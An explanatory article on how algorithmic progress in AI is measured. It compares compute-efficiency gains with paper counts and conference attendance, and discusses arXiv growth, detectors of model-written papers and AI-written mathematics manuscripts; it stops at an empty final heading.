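# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: paper counts and conference attendance compared with efficiency benchmarks

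## What is algorithmic progress in AI, and what would count as measuring it?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods used to build AI systems, as distinct from gains that come from more hardware or spending. Most people in the field agree that it happens but disagree widely about its speed, partly because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers have tried to measure it by counting research activity, such as papers published each year or conference attendance, and by tracking how much less computation it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance.

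### Training, compute and benchmarks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, a computer sets the parameters by running examples, such as sentences or labelled photographs, through the network. It compares the output with the right answer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. Language models first go through pre-training, a long run on general text, and then post-training, which shapes them for particular uses such as answering questions or writing code.

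Running a trained model is called inference. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research organisation Epoch AI, a developer pays for training once and can then copy the finished model freely, but pays for inference at every use. Studies of algorithmic progress mostly concern training. Hernandez and Brown (2020) focused on training in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* because they cared more about which systems it is possible to produce than about what it costs to run them.

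A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train it. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), a high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year performs about 1.1 million petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations), while the largest training run on record at the start of 2025 took 50 billion petaFLOP, or about 45,000 years of that card's work.

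Some developers publish these totals. When others do not, Epoch AI, which keeps the main database, estimates them from the hardware, the training time or the design of the model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, gives a margin of error of a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for the speculative entries.

Researchers compare AI systems using common tests called benchmarks. A famous one is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The system guesses what each photograph shows, and its "top-5 accuracy" is the share of photographs for which the right label is among its five best guesses. Researchers can also fix a score on a benchmark, called a performance threshold, and compare which methods reach it and what resources they need. Hernandez and Brown set the threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level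 of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks.

Hernandez and Brown name algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress. More compute means more arithmetic in training. Better data means more examples, or cleaner and more relevant ones. Algorithms cover everything else about how a model is designed and trained, including the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and how a developer splits a budget between a larger network and more text.

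The best-known change of architecture in language processing is the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes a passage's words in parallel and directly computes how much each word bears on each of the others. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, estimated that the Transformer used 61 times less training compute to pass the score of an LSTM-based system from three years earlier on a standard English-to-French test.

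Gains from better algorithms and gains from better data are hard to separate in practice. If a team filters low-quality text out of its training data, its next model may reach the same score as the last one with far less computation, just as it would with a better network architecture. Writers who cannot separate the two use the term "software progress" for efficiency gains from both. In a 2026 essay, Anson Ho of Epoch AI concedes that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for what he and others have been measuring, since much of it may come from data.

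### Why a record score does not isolate the method

Computer scientists can compare ordinary algorithms by counting the steps each takes to reach the same result. To sort a list of a million items, a naive method takes on the order of a trillion steps, while quicksort, a classic sorting method, takes roughly 20 million. Training a neural network has no perfect answer, only better and worse approximations, and Hernandez and Brown point out that researchers have therefore tended to report progress as a new best score on some benchmark, without regard to how much computation it took.

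However, a best score combines the effects of all three drivers. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, so much of the improvement in nearly any record from those years could have come from added compute. Our World in Data attributes a lot of the recent improvement in AI simply to larger versions of existing systems.

OpenAI's GPT series shows why performance gains are hard to interpret without knowing how much training compute each model used. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered generation used around 100 times the training compute of the one before, so its better performance was weak evidence of better methods. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, so a bigger training run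 cannot explain the improvement. Epoch attributes it to a new family of post-training techniques, which let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance.

The compute figures are estimates, because OpenAI has not published its own, and they cover only the final training run. Epoch thinks that GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run took less.

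Scores are also awkward units of progress. Hernandez and Brown compare a rise from 89% to 94% accuracy with one from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a little under half, while the second cuts them by a factor of about 500.

### Two readings of one curve

On a graph of performance against training compute, where each step to the right means ten times more compute, a single method traces a rising line as compute increases. A better method traces another line, above and to the left of the old one. Each model is one dot, and a record is a dot higher than all earlier dots. A record may come from using more compute with the old method or from using a better method, and you can't tell which from the dot's height alone.

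The gap between the two lines can serve as a measure of the improvement. The horizontal distance is the compute that the new method saves at a given score, and the vertical distance is the extra score it achieves with a given compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in both ways. Most of the literature uses the horizontal distance, for the good reason that FLOP, unlike scores, are the same unit in every year and on every task.

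Horizontal measurement yields no observed saving if the older training method never reached the threshold. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe a similar limit for the cost of running AI agents, where the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the system can reach that score.

The horizontal distance is called the efficiency gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines an algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalent term "compute-equivalent gain" and writes it as a function: if the old method with compute C performs as well as the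 new method with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that point.

Suppose an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some score and a new method needs 100. The efficiency gain is 10×. If the developer also increases its training compute from 1,000 units to 5,000, the new method does with those 5,000 units what the old one would have done with 50,000. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. It has grown 50×, a factor of 5 from the added compute and a factor of 10 from the method. Someone who saw only the score could not tell this case from one in which the developer kept the old method and used 50 times as much compute.

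A unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so raw compute figures need adjusting before they can be compared across years. OpenAI likens this to adjusting for inflation. For the largest experiments, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute up to 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over the same years (the gain reached 44-fold in 2019). They estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold, but flag this as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

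The multiplication assumes that the two lines on the graph are parallel, so that the gain is 10× at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the budget. If the gain in the toy case reaches 20× at a budget of 5,000 units, for example, effective compute has risen 100× without any further invention. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small LSTMs and Transformers side by side, with the Transformer's advantage rising from 7.9× at an easy threshold to 29× at a harder one. *GATE* acknowledges the same weakness in its own use of effective compute, which reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension.

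A technique can also produce a horizontal gain without a vertical one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, a large horizontal saving. But Ho notes in his essay that distillation gives no access to abilities beyond the large model's, so it does not produce a higher score from the same compute.

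### Inputs, outputs and proxies

Input measures record the effort that goes into research, such as people, money and hours, while output measures record what works better afterwards. The two can change at very different rates. Hernandez and Brown quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Someone who judged progress in chips by the number of researchers would have expected a huge acceleration, when the pace had only held steady.

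Conference attendance is an input measure, since it reflects how many people were interested enough to attend. Paper counts are slightly closer to an output measure because papers are products of research, but the count rises by one whether a paper changes how everybody trains models or changes nothing. Paper counts therefore behave much like an input measure when used to gauge methods, although Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, and others often present them as signs of progress. Benchmark records measure outputs, but they combine the effects of algorithms, data and compute. Efficiency gains are outputs with compute divided out, which makes them the closest of these measures to the algorithms, though they usually still include some effect of data.

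Paper counts, conference attendance, benchmark records and efficiency gains are all proxies for algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure directly. A good proxy changes when its target changes, and not when only other things change. Paper counts do poorly on the first requirement. The Transformer was a major advance, but its introduction added only one paper to the 2017 count. Benchmark records do poorly on the second because they can rise when developers use more chips. Efficiency gains do better on both, but errors in the compute figures carry over to them. If an analyst estimates a new model's compute at a third of its true value, the calculated efficiency gain will be three times too large.

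### Why forecasters care about the rate

AI forecasters usually multiply projected growth in training compute by projected improvement in algorithms to get growth in effective compute. *GATE* does this explicitly, setting the price of one effective FLOP at 1/(H × S), where H is the computation that a dollar of hardware buys and S is the efficiency of the software. Unlike a better chip, which helps only those who buy it, a better algorithm improves the output of every chip already installed.

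Growth in compute is fairly well measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms for pre-training improved about 3× a year from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows about 3,400-fold in three years. If algorithms improve 16× a year instead, it grows 512,000-fold. The estimates differ in period and scope, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a forecaster still has to choose a rate, and any error in it compounds every year.

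Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" forecast, one of the most prominent models of when human-level AI might arrive, originally had a median of around 2050. Ho cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Errors in estimating compute growth can also distort forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the length of task that AI systems can complete grows in proportion to compute, so if compute growth halves, so does the growth in task length.

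Measuring algorithmic progress matters most in the debate over whether AI could speed up its own development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, with no growth in chips or human staff, and asks when progress would keep accelerating. The answer depends partly on how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This number must be above 1, or the loop fades. AI systems must also take over research tasks fast enough, a condition that looks easier to meet. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and sustained acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome. Sustained acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with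 the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The returns to research are growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort, so a forecaster who wants to estimate them needs both an output measure and an input measure.

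## How are AI papers and conference attendance counted, and what are the counts used for?

Paper counts and attendance figures are the easiest input measures of AI research to get, since several organisations already compile them. The best-known compilation is the AI Index, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its 2026 edition reports about 258,000 AI papers for 2024 and about 101,000 attendees at selected AI conferences in 2025. Other reasonable counts of AI papers give growth rates up to five times higher, mostly because of decisions the counters make before they start counting.

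### How the AI Index counts papers

*Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index report, bases its paper counts on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, authors and institutions that the AI Index has used since 2025. The counts include only English-language papers, so they leave out articles in Chinese-language journals, for example. They also leave out any research missing from OpenAlex.

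The team then picks out the papers about AI with the CSO Classifier, a program that assigns topics to computer science papers from details such as the title and abstract. The program uses a map of 15,000 topics and 166,000 relationships between them. It first matches topic names that appear word for word in the text. It then uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, to find topics that the text implies but doesn't name. Finally, it drops topics that look out of place and adds the broader fields that the remaining topics belong to. If an abstract mentions only "convolutional networks", the program can still file the paper under machine learning.

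The resulting definition of AI is broad. The 2024 papers include 118,000 on computer vision, 53,000 on natural language processing, 34,000 on generative AI, 17,000 on evolutionary computation and 5,000 on robotics. These counts overlap because one paper can carry several topic labels, which makes the chapter's percentages easy to misread. Stanford HAI gives machine learning as 37% of AI research in 2024, but that is its share of the chart's labels, which total about 529,000 for 258,000 papers. About 76% of the papers carry the machine learning label.

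Stanford HAI dates each paper by its most recent version, according to its methods appendix, so a paper posted online in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024 counts for 2024. Its chart of venues for 2024 shows 124,000 journal papers, 62,000 conference papers and 62,500 papers in repositories, which are websites where researchers post work before peer review or without it. The chapter's text puts journals at 62.8% of the total, but by the chart's figures they are a little under half, so one of the two is wrong. Leaving out the repository papers would cut the total by about a quarter. The split for the latest year is provisional, because many papers appear in a repository first and in a journal or conference later.

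The total number of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. This is growth of about 8.8% a year, which doubles the count in a little over eight years. Growth in 2024 was slower, at 6.3%, and if that continued the next doubling would take more than eleven years. Conference papers grew more slowly than the rest. Their share fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, which implies an increase from about 37,000 papers to about 62,000, or under 5% a year.

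### How the AI Index counts attendance

The AI Index team used the attendance totals that conference organisers had posted online, and wrote to the organisers when no total was posted. Total attendance in 2025 across the conferences on the list was 101,120. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had 26,380 attendees, just over a quarter of the total. ICLR, another general machine learning conference, had 11,040, and the computer vision conference CVPR had 9,380. The smallest conference on the list was KR, on knowledge representation, with 180.

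The attendance total depends heavily on which conferences are counted. The chapter's text names 16, but the individual figures add up to the published total only if ACL, a language-processing conference with 6,330 attendees, is added. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which republished the previous edition's series, covered 13. Comparing the 2024 total from one edition with the 2025 total from the next therefore risks counting added conferences as growth. ICCV, a computer vision conference with 7,730 attendees in 2025, also raises the total in odd-numbered years because it meets only every other year.

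The list of conferences also depends on what counts as AI. Two robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, account for about 15,000 of the 101,000 attendees. Someone interested in how neural networks are trained might count only NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three big general machine learning conferences, which had about 45,000 attendees in total.

Conference organisers do not all count the same thing. The totals combine in-person and online attendees, and Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) notes that the spread of online and hybrid formats complicates comparisons over time. ICML's attendance spiked in 2021, when the conference was held online.

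### Faster counts from arXiv

Many AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, an online repository, and choose one or more subject categories for each paper. The main categories for AI are cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.LG (machine learning) and cs.CL (computation and language, which covers language models). arXiv publishes monthly totals and lets anyone query the categories, so an analyst can count AI papers without using a classifier to identify them or waiting for journals to publish them.

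Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, counted the papers posted each month in cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing) and stat.ML (machine learning within statistics). They found that the monthly count doubled roughly every 23 months, or about 44% growth a year.

*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reported similar growth in an older series, which ran from 1993 to 2019. It found that AI preprints on arXiv had grown about tenfold every six years, or 47% a year, but that rate probably describes only part of the period. Over 25 years, it would multiply the count about 15,000 times. The paper's other figures, fewer than 30 preprints a year at the start and 3.8 an hour (about 33,000 a year) in 2019, suggest growth closer to a thousandfold.

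The newest figures come from *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (2026), a preprint by Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London. He fitted a constant percentage growth rate to monthly counts from January 2022 to November 2025, adjusting for the time of year and the number of weekdays in each month. The cs.AI category grew 47% a year and cs.CL 44%, so both doubled in a little under two years, much as Krenn and colleagues had found for the earlier period. But cs.LG grew only 18% a year. Contaldi discloses that an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. The totals it retrieved are within about 2% of arXiv's published totals.

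Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found slower growth over a much longer period. AI patents and publications doubled only about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two.

The table gives each estimate as both a growth rate and a doubling time. Where a source gave only one, the other is calculated from it.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
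|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | AI patents and publications | Long run | 7% | 10 years |
| Stanford HAI | AI papers in OpenAlex, all venues | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Krenn and colleagues | arXiv papers in four AI categories | To about 2020 | 44% | 23 months |
| Contaldi | arXiv, cs.AI | 2022–2025 | 47% | 22 months |
| Contaldi | arXiv, cs.CL | 2022–2025 | 44% | 23 months |
| Contaldi | arXiv, cs.LG | 2022–2025 | 18% | 4.3 years |
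| Contaldi | arXiv, all computer science | 2022–2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Contaldi | arXiv, everything outside computer science | 2022–2025 | 8% | 9 years |

Over five years, growth of 8.8% a year increases the number of papers by about half, while growth of 47% a year multiplies it by nearly seven.

### Why the growth rates differ

Much of the gap comes from what each database holds. OpenAlex covers journals, conferences and books as well as repositories, so it includes much research from fields and institutions that were already publishing steadily in 2013. The arXiv count starts from a smaller base and includes only papers that researchers choose to post there. If researchers who used to send their papers only to journals begin posting them on arXiv too, the arXiv count rises even if the amount of research stays the same.

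The definition of AI matters at least as much. Under the AI Index's broad definition, the number of AI papers grew 8.8% a year, about as fast as the number of arXiv papers outside computer science grew between 2022 and 2025. The periods and databases differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the broad count includes many papers from areas that never grew quickly. Growth in papers on language models alone would be much closer to growth in cs.CL.

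Authors choose the arXiv categories for their own papers, and their habits can change. Papers in cs.AI grew 47% a year and those in cs.LG only 18%, which is odd because most current AI research is machine learning. In September 2026 the two categories were nearly equal, with 6,008 and 5,730 papers, but working backwards from Contaldi's growth rates suggests that cs.LG was more than twice as large at the start of 2022. His figures count a paper in every category its authors list, so one explanation is that more authors now add cs.AI to papers they would once have filed only under cs.LG or another heading. He does not test this. By contrast, *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), a proposal for a tool to spot promising papers early, leaves papers cross-listed from other fields out of its count of computer science papers on arXiv.

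Counts also depend on the stage at which a paper is counted. A conference can report submissions, the papers people tried to publish there, or acceptances, the papers its reviewers approved. If one conference rejects a paper and another accepts it, the paper adds two to their combined submissions and one to their combined acceptances. Submissions track researchers' effort more closely, because acceptances also depend on how large the organisers want the conference to be.

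*Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) counts 87,137 papers accepted at 11 leading conferences from 2014 to 2023, an average of about 8,700 a year. That is a small part of the conference literature in the AI Index, which had about 37,000 conference papers in 2013 alone. Acceptances rose at nearly all of the 11 conferences. The exception was IJCAI, a general AI conference, where the number of papers has levelled off in recent years. Azad and Banu attribute this to its limit of eight submissions per person per year. If they are right, the levelling off reflects a change in the rules and is weak evidence about interest in AI.

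More than 13,000 authors had a paper at NeurIPS in 2023. But at CVPR that year, about 1% of authors had their names on more than half of the papers, and one researcher published over 80 papers across the 11 conferences. A rise in papers can come from more researchers or from the same researchers putting their names on more papers, and an economist measuring research effort would treat the two differently.

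Finally, the counts end at different dates. The AI Index published its 2024 paper count in April 2026, while arXiv's monthly figures are available almost immediately. The AI Index's total therefore does not cover the latest two years, in which arXiv's cs.AI count roughly doubled.

### What people use the counts for

People most often use the counts to describe how busy the field is. The first AI Index, in 2017, put its counts under the heading "volume of activity", apart from its measures of technical performance. The 2026 edition also separates them, with papers and attendance in the chapter on research and development and benchmark results in the next one. Stanford HAI describes publications as a signal of research activity and attendance as a view of the community's engagement. It also cautions that "publication volume is not a measure of research quality", a caveat that people who quote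 the numbers often leave out. In the same sentence, however, it recommends the count as a consistent way to track the research frontier. This stronger claim is doubtful because the total gives every paper equal weight.

Governments and journalists often use the counts to compare countries. Stanford HAI's headline finding is that China leads in research while the United States leads in developing notable models. In 2024 China accounted for 17.8% of AI papers, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. China also had the largest share of citations, at 20.6%. The notable models come from a hand-picked list that Epoch AI maintains. Stanford HAI's chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese releases in 2025, while its web summary gives 59 and 35.

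Each country's share of AI papers is less certain than it looks, because 39.3% of the 2024 papers have no known country. That is much larger than the gap between China and the United States, which is only about 10 percentage points. China's lead is probably real, especially since the count leaves out papers in Chinese, but its size depends on who wrote the unlabelled papers. The American share fell by three points in the same year that the unknown share jumped. Stanford HAI thinks the jump probably reflects changes in the underlying records, so some of the apparent American decline may come from papers losing their country label.

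Counting only influential papers narrows the gap between China and the United States and puts the United States ahead. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an American author and 41 a Chinese one, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. A paper with authors from both countries counts for both. The split by sector also depends on the measure. Universities produced 68% of the 2024 papers whose authors had a known affiliation and companies produced 11%, but companies released over 90% of the notable models in 2025.

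Policy analysts also use paper counts to see which topics are growing. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed an approach that tracks the growth of publications on a topic, who writes them and where, and also examines technical results more closely. It treats a surge in papers as evidence of researchers' interest in the topic and uses the technical results to judge whether the methods are improving.

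Krenn and colleagues went beyond tracking topics and tried to predict which ones researchers would connect next. They drew 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 arXiv papers and linked any two that appeared together. Teams then ranked 10 million pairs of unlinked concepts by how likely researchers were to connect them in the following years. The best methods ranked a pair that was later connected above one that was not about 93% of the time, and over 99.5% of the time for pairs that appeared in at least three later papers. The network also roughly shows how the field's interests changed. The most connected concept was "decision tree" in 1994, "logic program" in 2000 and "neural network" from 2015. Over the years a few concepts took a growing share of the links. Krenn and colleagues suggest that the field may have been converging on a few methods, or that authors may only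 have begun to use the same words for them.

Forecasters use the counts because a question about them has a clear answer on a fixed date. Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, has asked tournament entrants to predict future numbers of AI papers on arXiv. A question about how much AI methods will improve is harder to settle. An accurate forecast of the number of papers doesn't show that the forecaster can predict improvement in the methods.

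Even forecasting paper counts is difficult. *KnowMe Paper Radar* forecasts counts for the 12 months after each of five starting dates between October 2023 and October 2025, and its results vary with the assumed growth law, such as whether the count rises by a fixed number or a fixed percentage each year. In Contaldi's data, extending the trends of 2022 to 2025 over the next ten months would have produced a forecast for cs.AI that was only about 5% too high on average. But counts were 21% below the trend in language research and 27% above it in mathematics, after AI agents able to work at length on their own became available.

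The rules can also change. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. By 23 October, the month's total had reached 31,672, which was 14% more than in all of October 2025, so the limit had not yet visibly reduced the count.

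## What do paper and attendance counts miss about progress in algorithms?

Counts of papers or attendees can stand in for algorithmic progress only if more people take up AI research, they write more papers, the papers contain new ideas, some of the ideas work, and developers of AI systems adopt them. The early steps have changed quickly since 2023, because language models now do much of the writing, but long before then the later steps were already less reliable than they seemed.

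### People at conferences

Conference attendance depends on how organisers admit people. Tickets for NeurIPS 2018 sold out in under twelve minutes, and the organisers held a lottery the next year. When demand exceeds capacity, attendance reflects the size of the venue, and growth may only mean that the organisers booked a larger one.

An online conference has no such limit, and nobody needs a flight or a visa to attend, which probably explains ICML's 2021 spike. Organisers find online attendance hard to measure exactly, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Someone who watches one talk from home may count as much as someone who presents a paper and stays all week. An attendance growth rate that starts or ends in the pandemic years, when many conferences moved online, can be very misleading.

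### Papers that take less work to write

Until recently, one person could write only so many papers in a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announces arXiv's limit of two papers a month. It says that moderators used to restrain anyone who submitted far more than one person could naturally write, but that AI tools have put that natural limit in doubt. arXiv's September submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in 2026. Boboris also reports that submissions per author have risen sharply across open repositories, which means that the number of papers is growing faster than the number of authors.

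Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of this comes from language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science). To build a detector of model-written text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They counted researchers as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract. Adopters later posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar non-adopters. The gains reached 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that the models mainly save people the work of writing in a second language.

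However, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this method shows a rise even when there is none. Someone who posts five papers in a month has more chances of a flag than someone who posts one, so the first flag tends to come in a busy month. The earlier months in the study period have no flags by definition, so they tend to be quiet. Comparing output after the first flag with output just before it therefore means comparing normal months with unusually quiet ones.

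Suppose each paper has a probability p of being flagged, and a researcher's monthly output varies randomly around a fixed average (a Poisson distribution). In the month before the first flag, expected output is only 1 − p times the average. Later months return to the average, so output appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p) even though the researcher's habits have not changed. If p is 0.3, the apparent increase is 43%.

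Renault and colleagues then tried the method on real arXiv data. Their replication of the original analysis gave an average rise in output of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing an ordinary word ("data", "paper" or "find"), the rise was about 45%. When they ran the detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, they still found a rise of about 12%. They conclude only that this design cannot show that language models raise output, not that the models leave it unchanged. Kusumegi and colleagues had themselves warned that they could not establish cause.

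Filimonovic and colleagues, cited in the survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), compared matched social and behavioural scientists and also found that AI adoption was associated with higher output, by 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. They too inferred adoption from the text of papers, so people who were already becoming more productive may account for some of the difference.

None of these figures covers AI research, because Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI categories to avoid mistaking the growth of the field for an effect of the tools. How much language models have inflated the count of AI papers is therefore unknown, although computer science authors clearly use them heavily. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a detector called Pangram flagged 2.7% of ordinary computer science papers in 2023 and 23.3% in 2025. For review papers, which summarise earlier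 work and need no new result, the share rose from 7.4% to 43.3%. A second method gave lower figures for 2025, with 18.9% for ordinary papers and 28.2% for reviews.

Detectors are a poor basis for correcting the counts, because their readings are unstable. According to *MELD* (2026), which describes another detector, the flagged share in cs.AI fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. Authors are unlikely to have given up AI tools in half a year, so newer models probably write in ways that the detector misses. A flag also doesn't show whether a researcher used a model to polish the abstract or to write the whole paper, or whether the paper would have appeared anyway.

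### How arXiv and the conferences responded

arXiv has tightened its rules step by step. At the end of October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In May 2026, ETV Bharat (2026) reported, it threatened a one-year ban for authors who post AI-generated text without checking it, with invented references or leftover chatbot instructions as the typical evidence. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, said that a fairly small share of authors sends in many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

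According to the Insider (2026), October's limit includes rejected papers, because they also take up moderators' time, and counts a paper with several authors only against the person who uploads it. A team of five could therefore still post ten papers a month. The Insider also reports that submissions to cs.AI rose more than sixfold in two years, while those in other sections doubled. When cross-listed papers are included, cs.AI roughly doubled over the same period, so the larger figure may cover only papers with cs.AI as their main category.

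Conferences have made similar changes. CVPR limited each author to 25 submissions in 2025, and ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models for its 2026 conference or risk rejection. Like IJCAI's older cap, each of these rules can change the number of papers even if the research stays the same.

### Output without headcount

The clearest case of paper counts no longer reflecting human work comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, written by a model it had not released. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium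 service. Even if every manuscript counts as a separate result, the total is about 2,200 hours, or three months of continuous use by one subscriber, excluding any time the model spent on problems it failed to solve.

Between 5 and 7 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while the number of mathematicians in the world stayed about the same. The manuscripts equal nearly 2% of what arXiv received across all sciences in its record month, and one person would need thirty years to post them at the rate arXiv permits. Because they are on GitHub, arXiv's totals don't include them. An analyst who wants to include them must also decide whether to count them as 722 papers or 372.

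OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model. The quality of the manuscripts varies widely. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that three were withdrawn the next day after a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised another 14. By late November, about 42% of the main results had computer-checkable proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some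 of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, that one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

Ordinary authors are also turning to AI, but more gradually. The detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged 17.6% of sampled arXiv proofs as AI-generated by August 2026, and it had wrongly flagged only 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT. Mathematics may be a special case because a computer can check a proof, while a new way of training neural networks needs experiments. Mathematics submissions to arXiv surged recently but language research submissions did not, so counts of AI papers may still track the number of researchers more closely than counts of mathematics papers do.

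### Papers and ideas

A paper count gives a small variation on an existing method the same weight as the Transformer paper. Authors have good reasons to produce such variations, which are quicker to do and familiar to reviewers, and careers often depend on the number of papers. The Insider reports that arXiv's moderators increasingly see thin papers on narrow topics and single pieces of work that authors have split into several papers. A project split into three papers adds three to the count without adding any new ideas.

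More papers can make it harder for a new idea to get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to those that were already highly cited, and new papers were less likely to join them. Chu and Evans suggest that overwhelmed readers fall back on work they already know. This association across science in general does not prove that the growth of AI research has slowed its ideas, but it does make it unsafe to assume that twice as many papers contain twice as many important ideas.

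Language models have also removed a rough sign of quality that readers used to rely on. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers written without the help of language models, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers written with that help, those with more complex prose were less likely to do so. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a machine learning conference. An analyst therefore cannot correct a paper count by keeping only the papers that look carefully written.

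### Ideas that work

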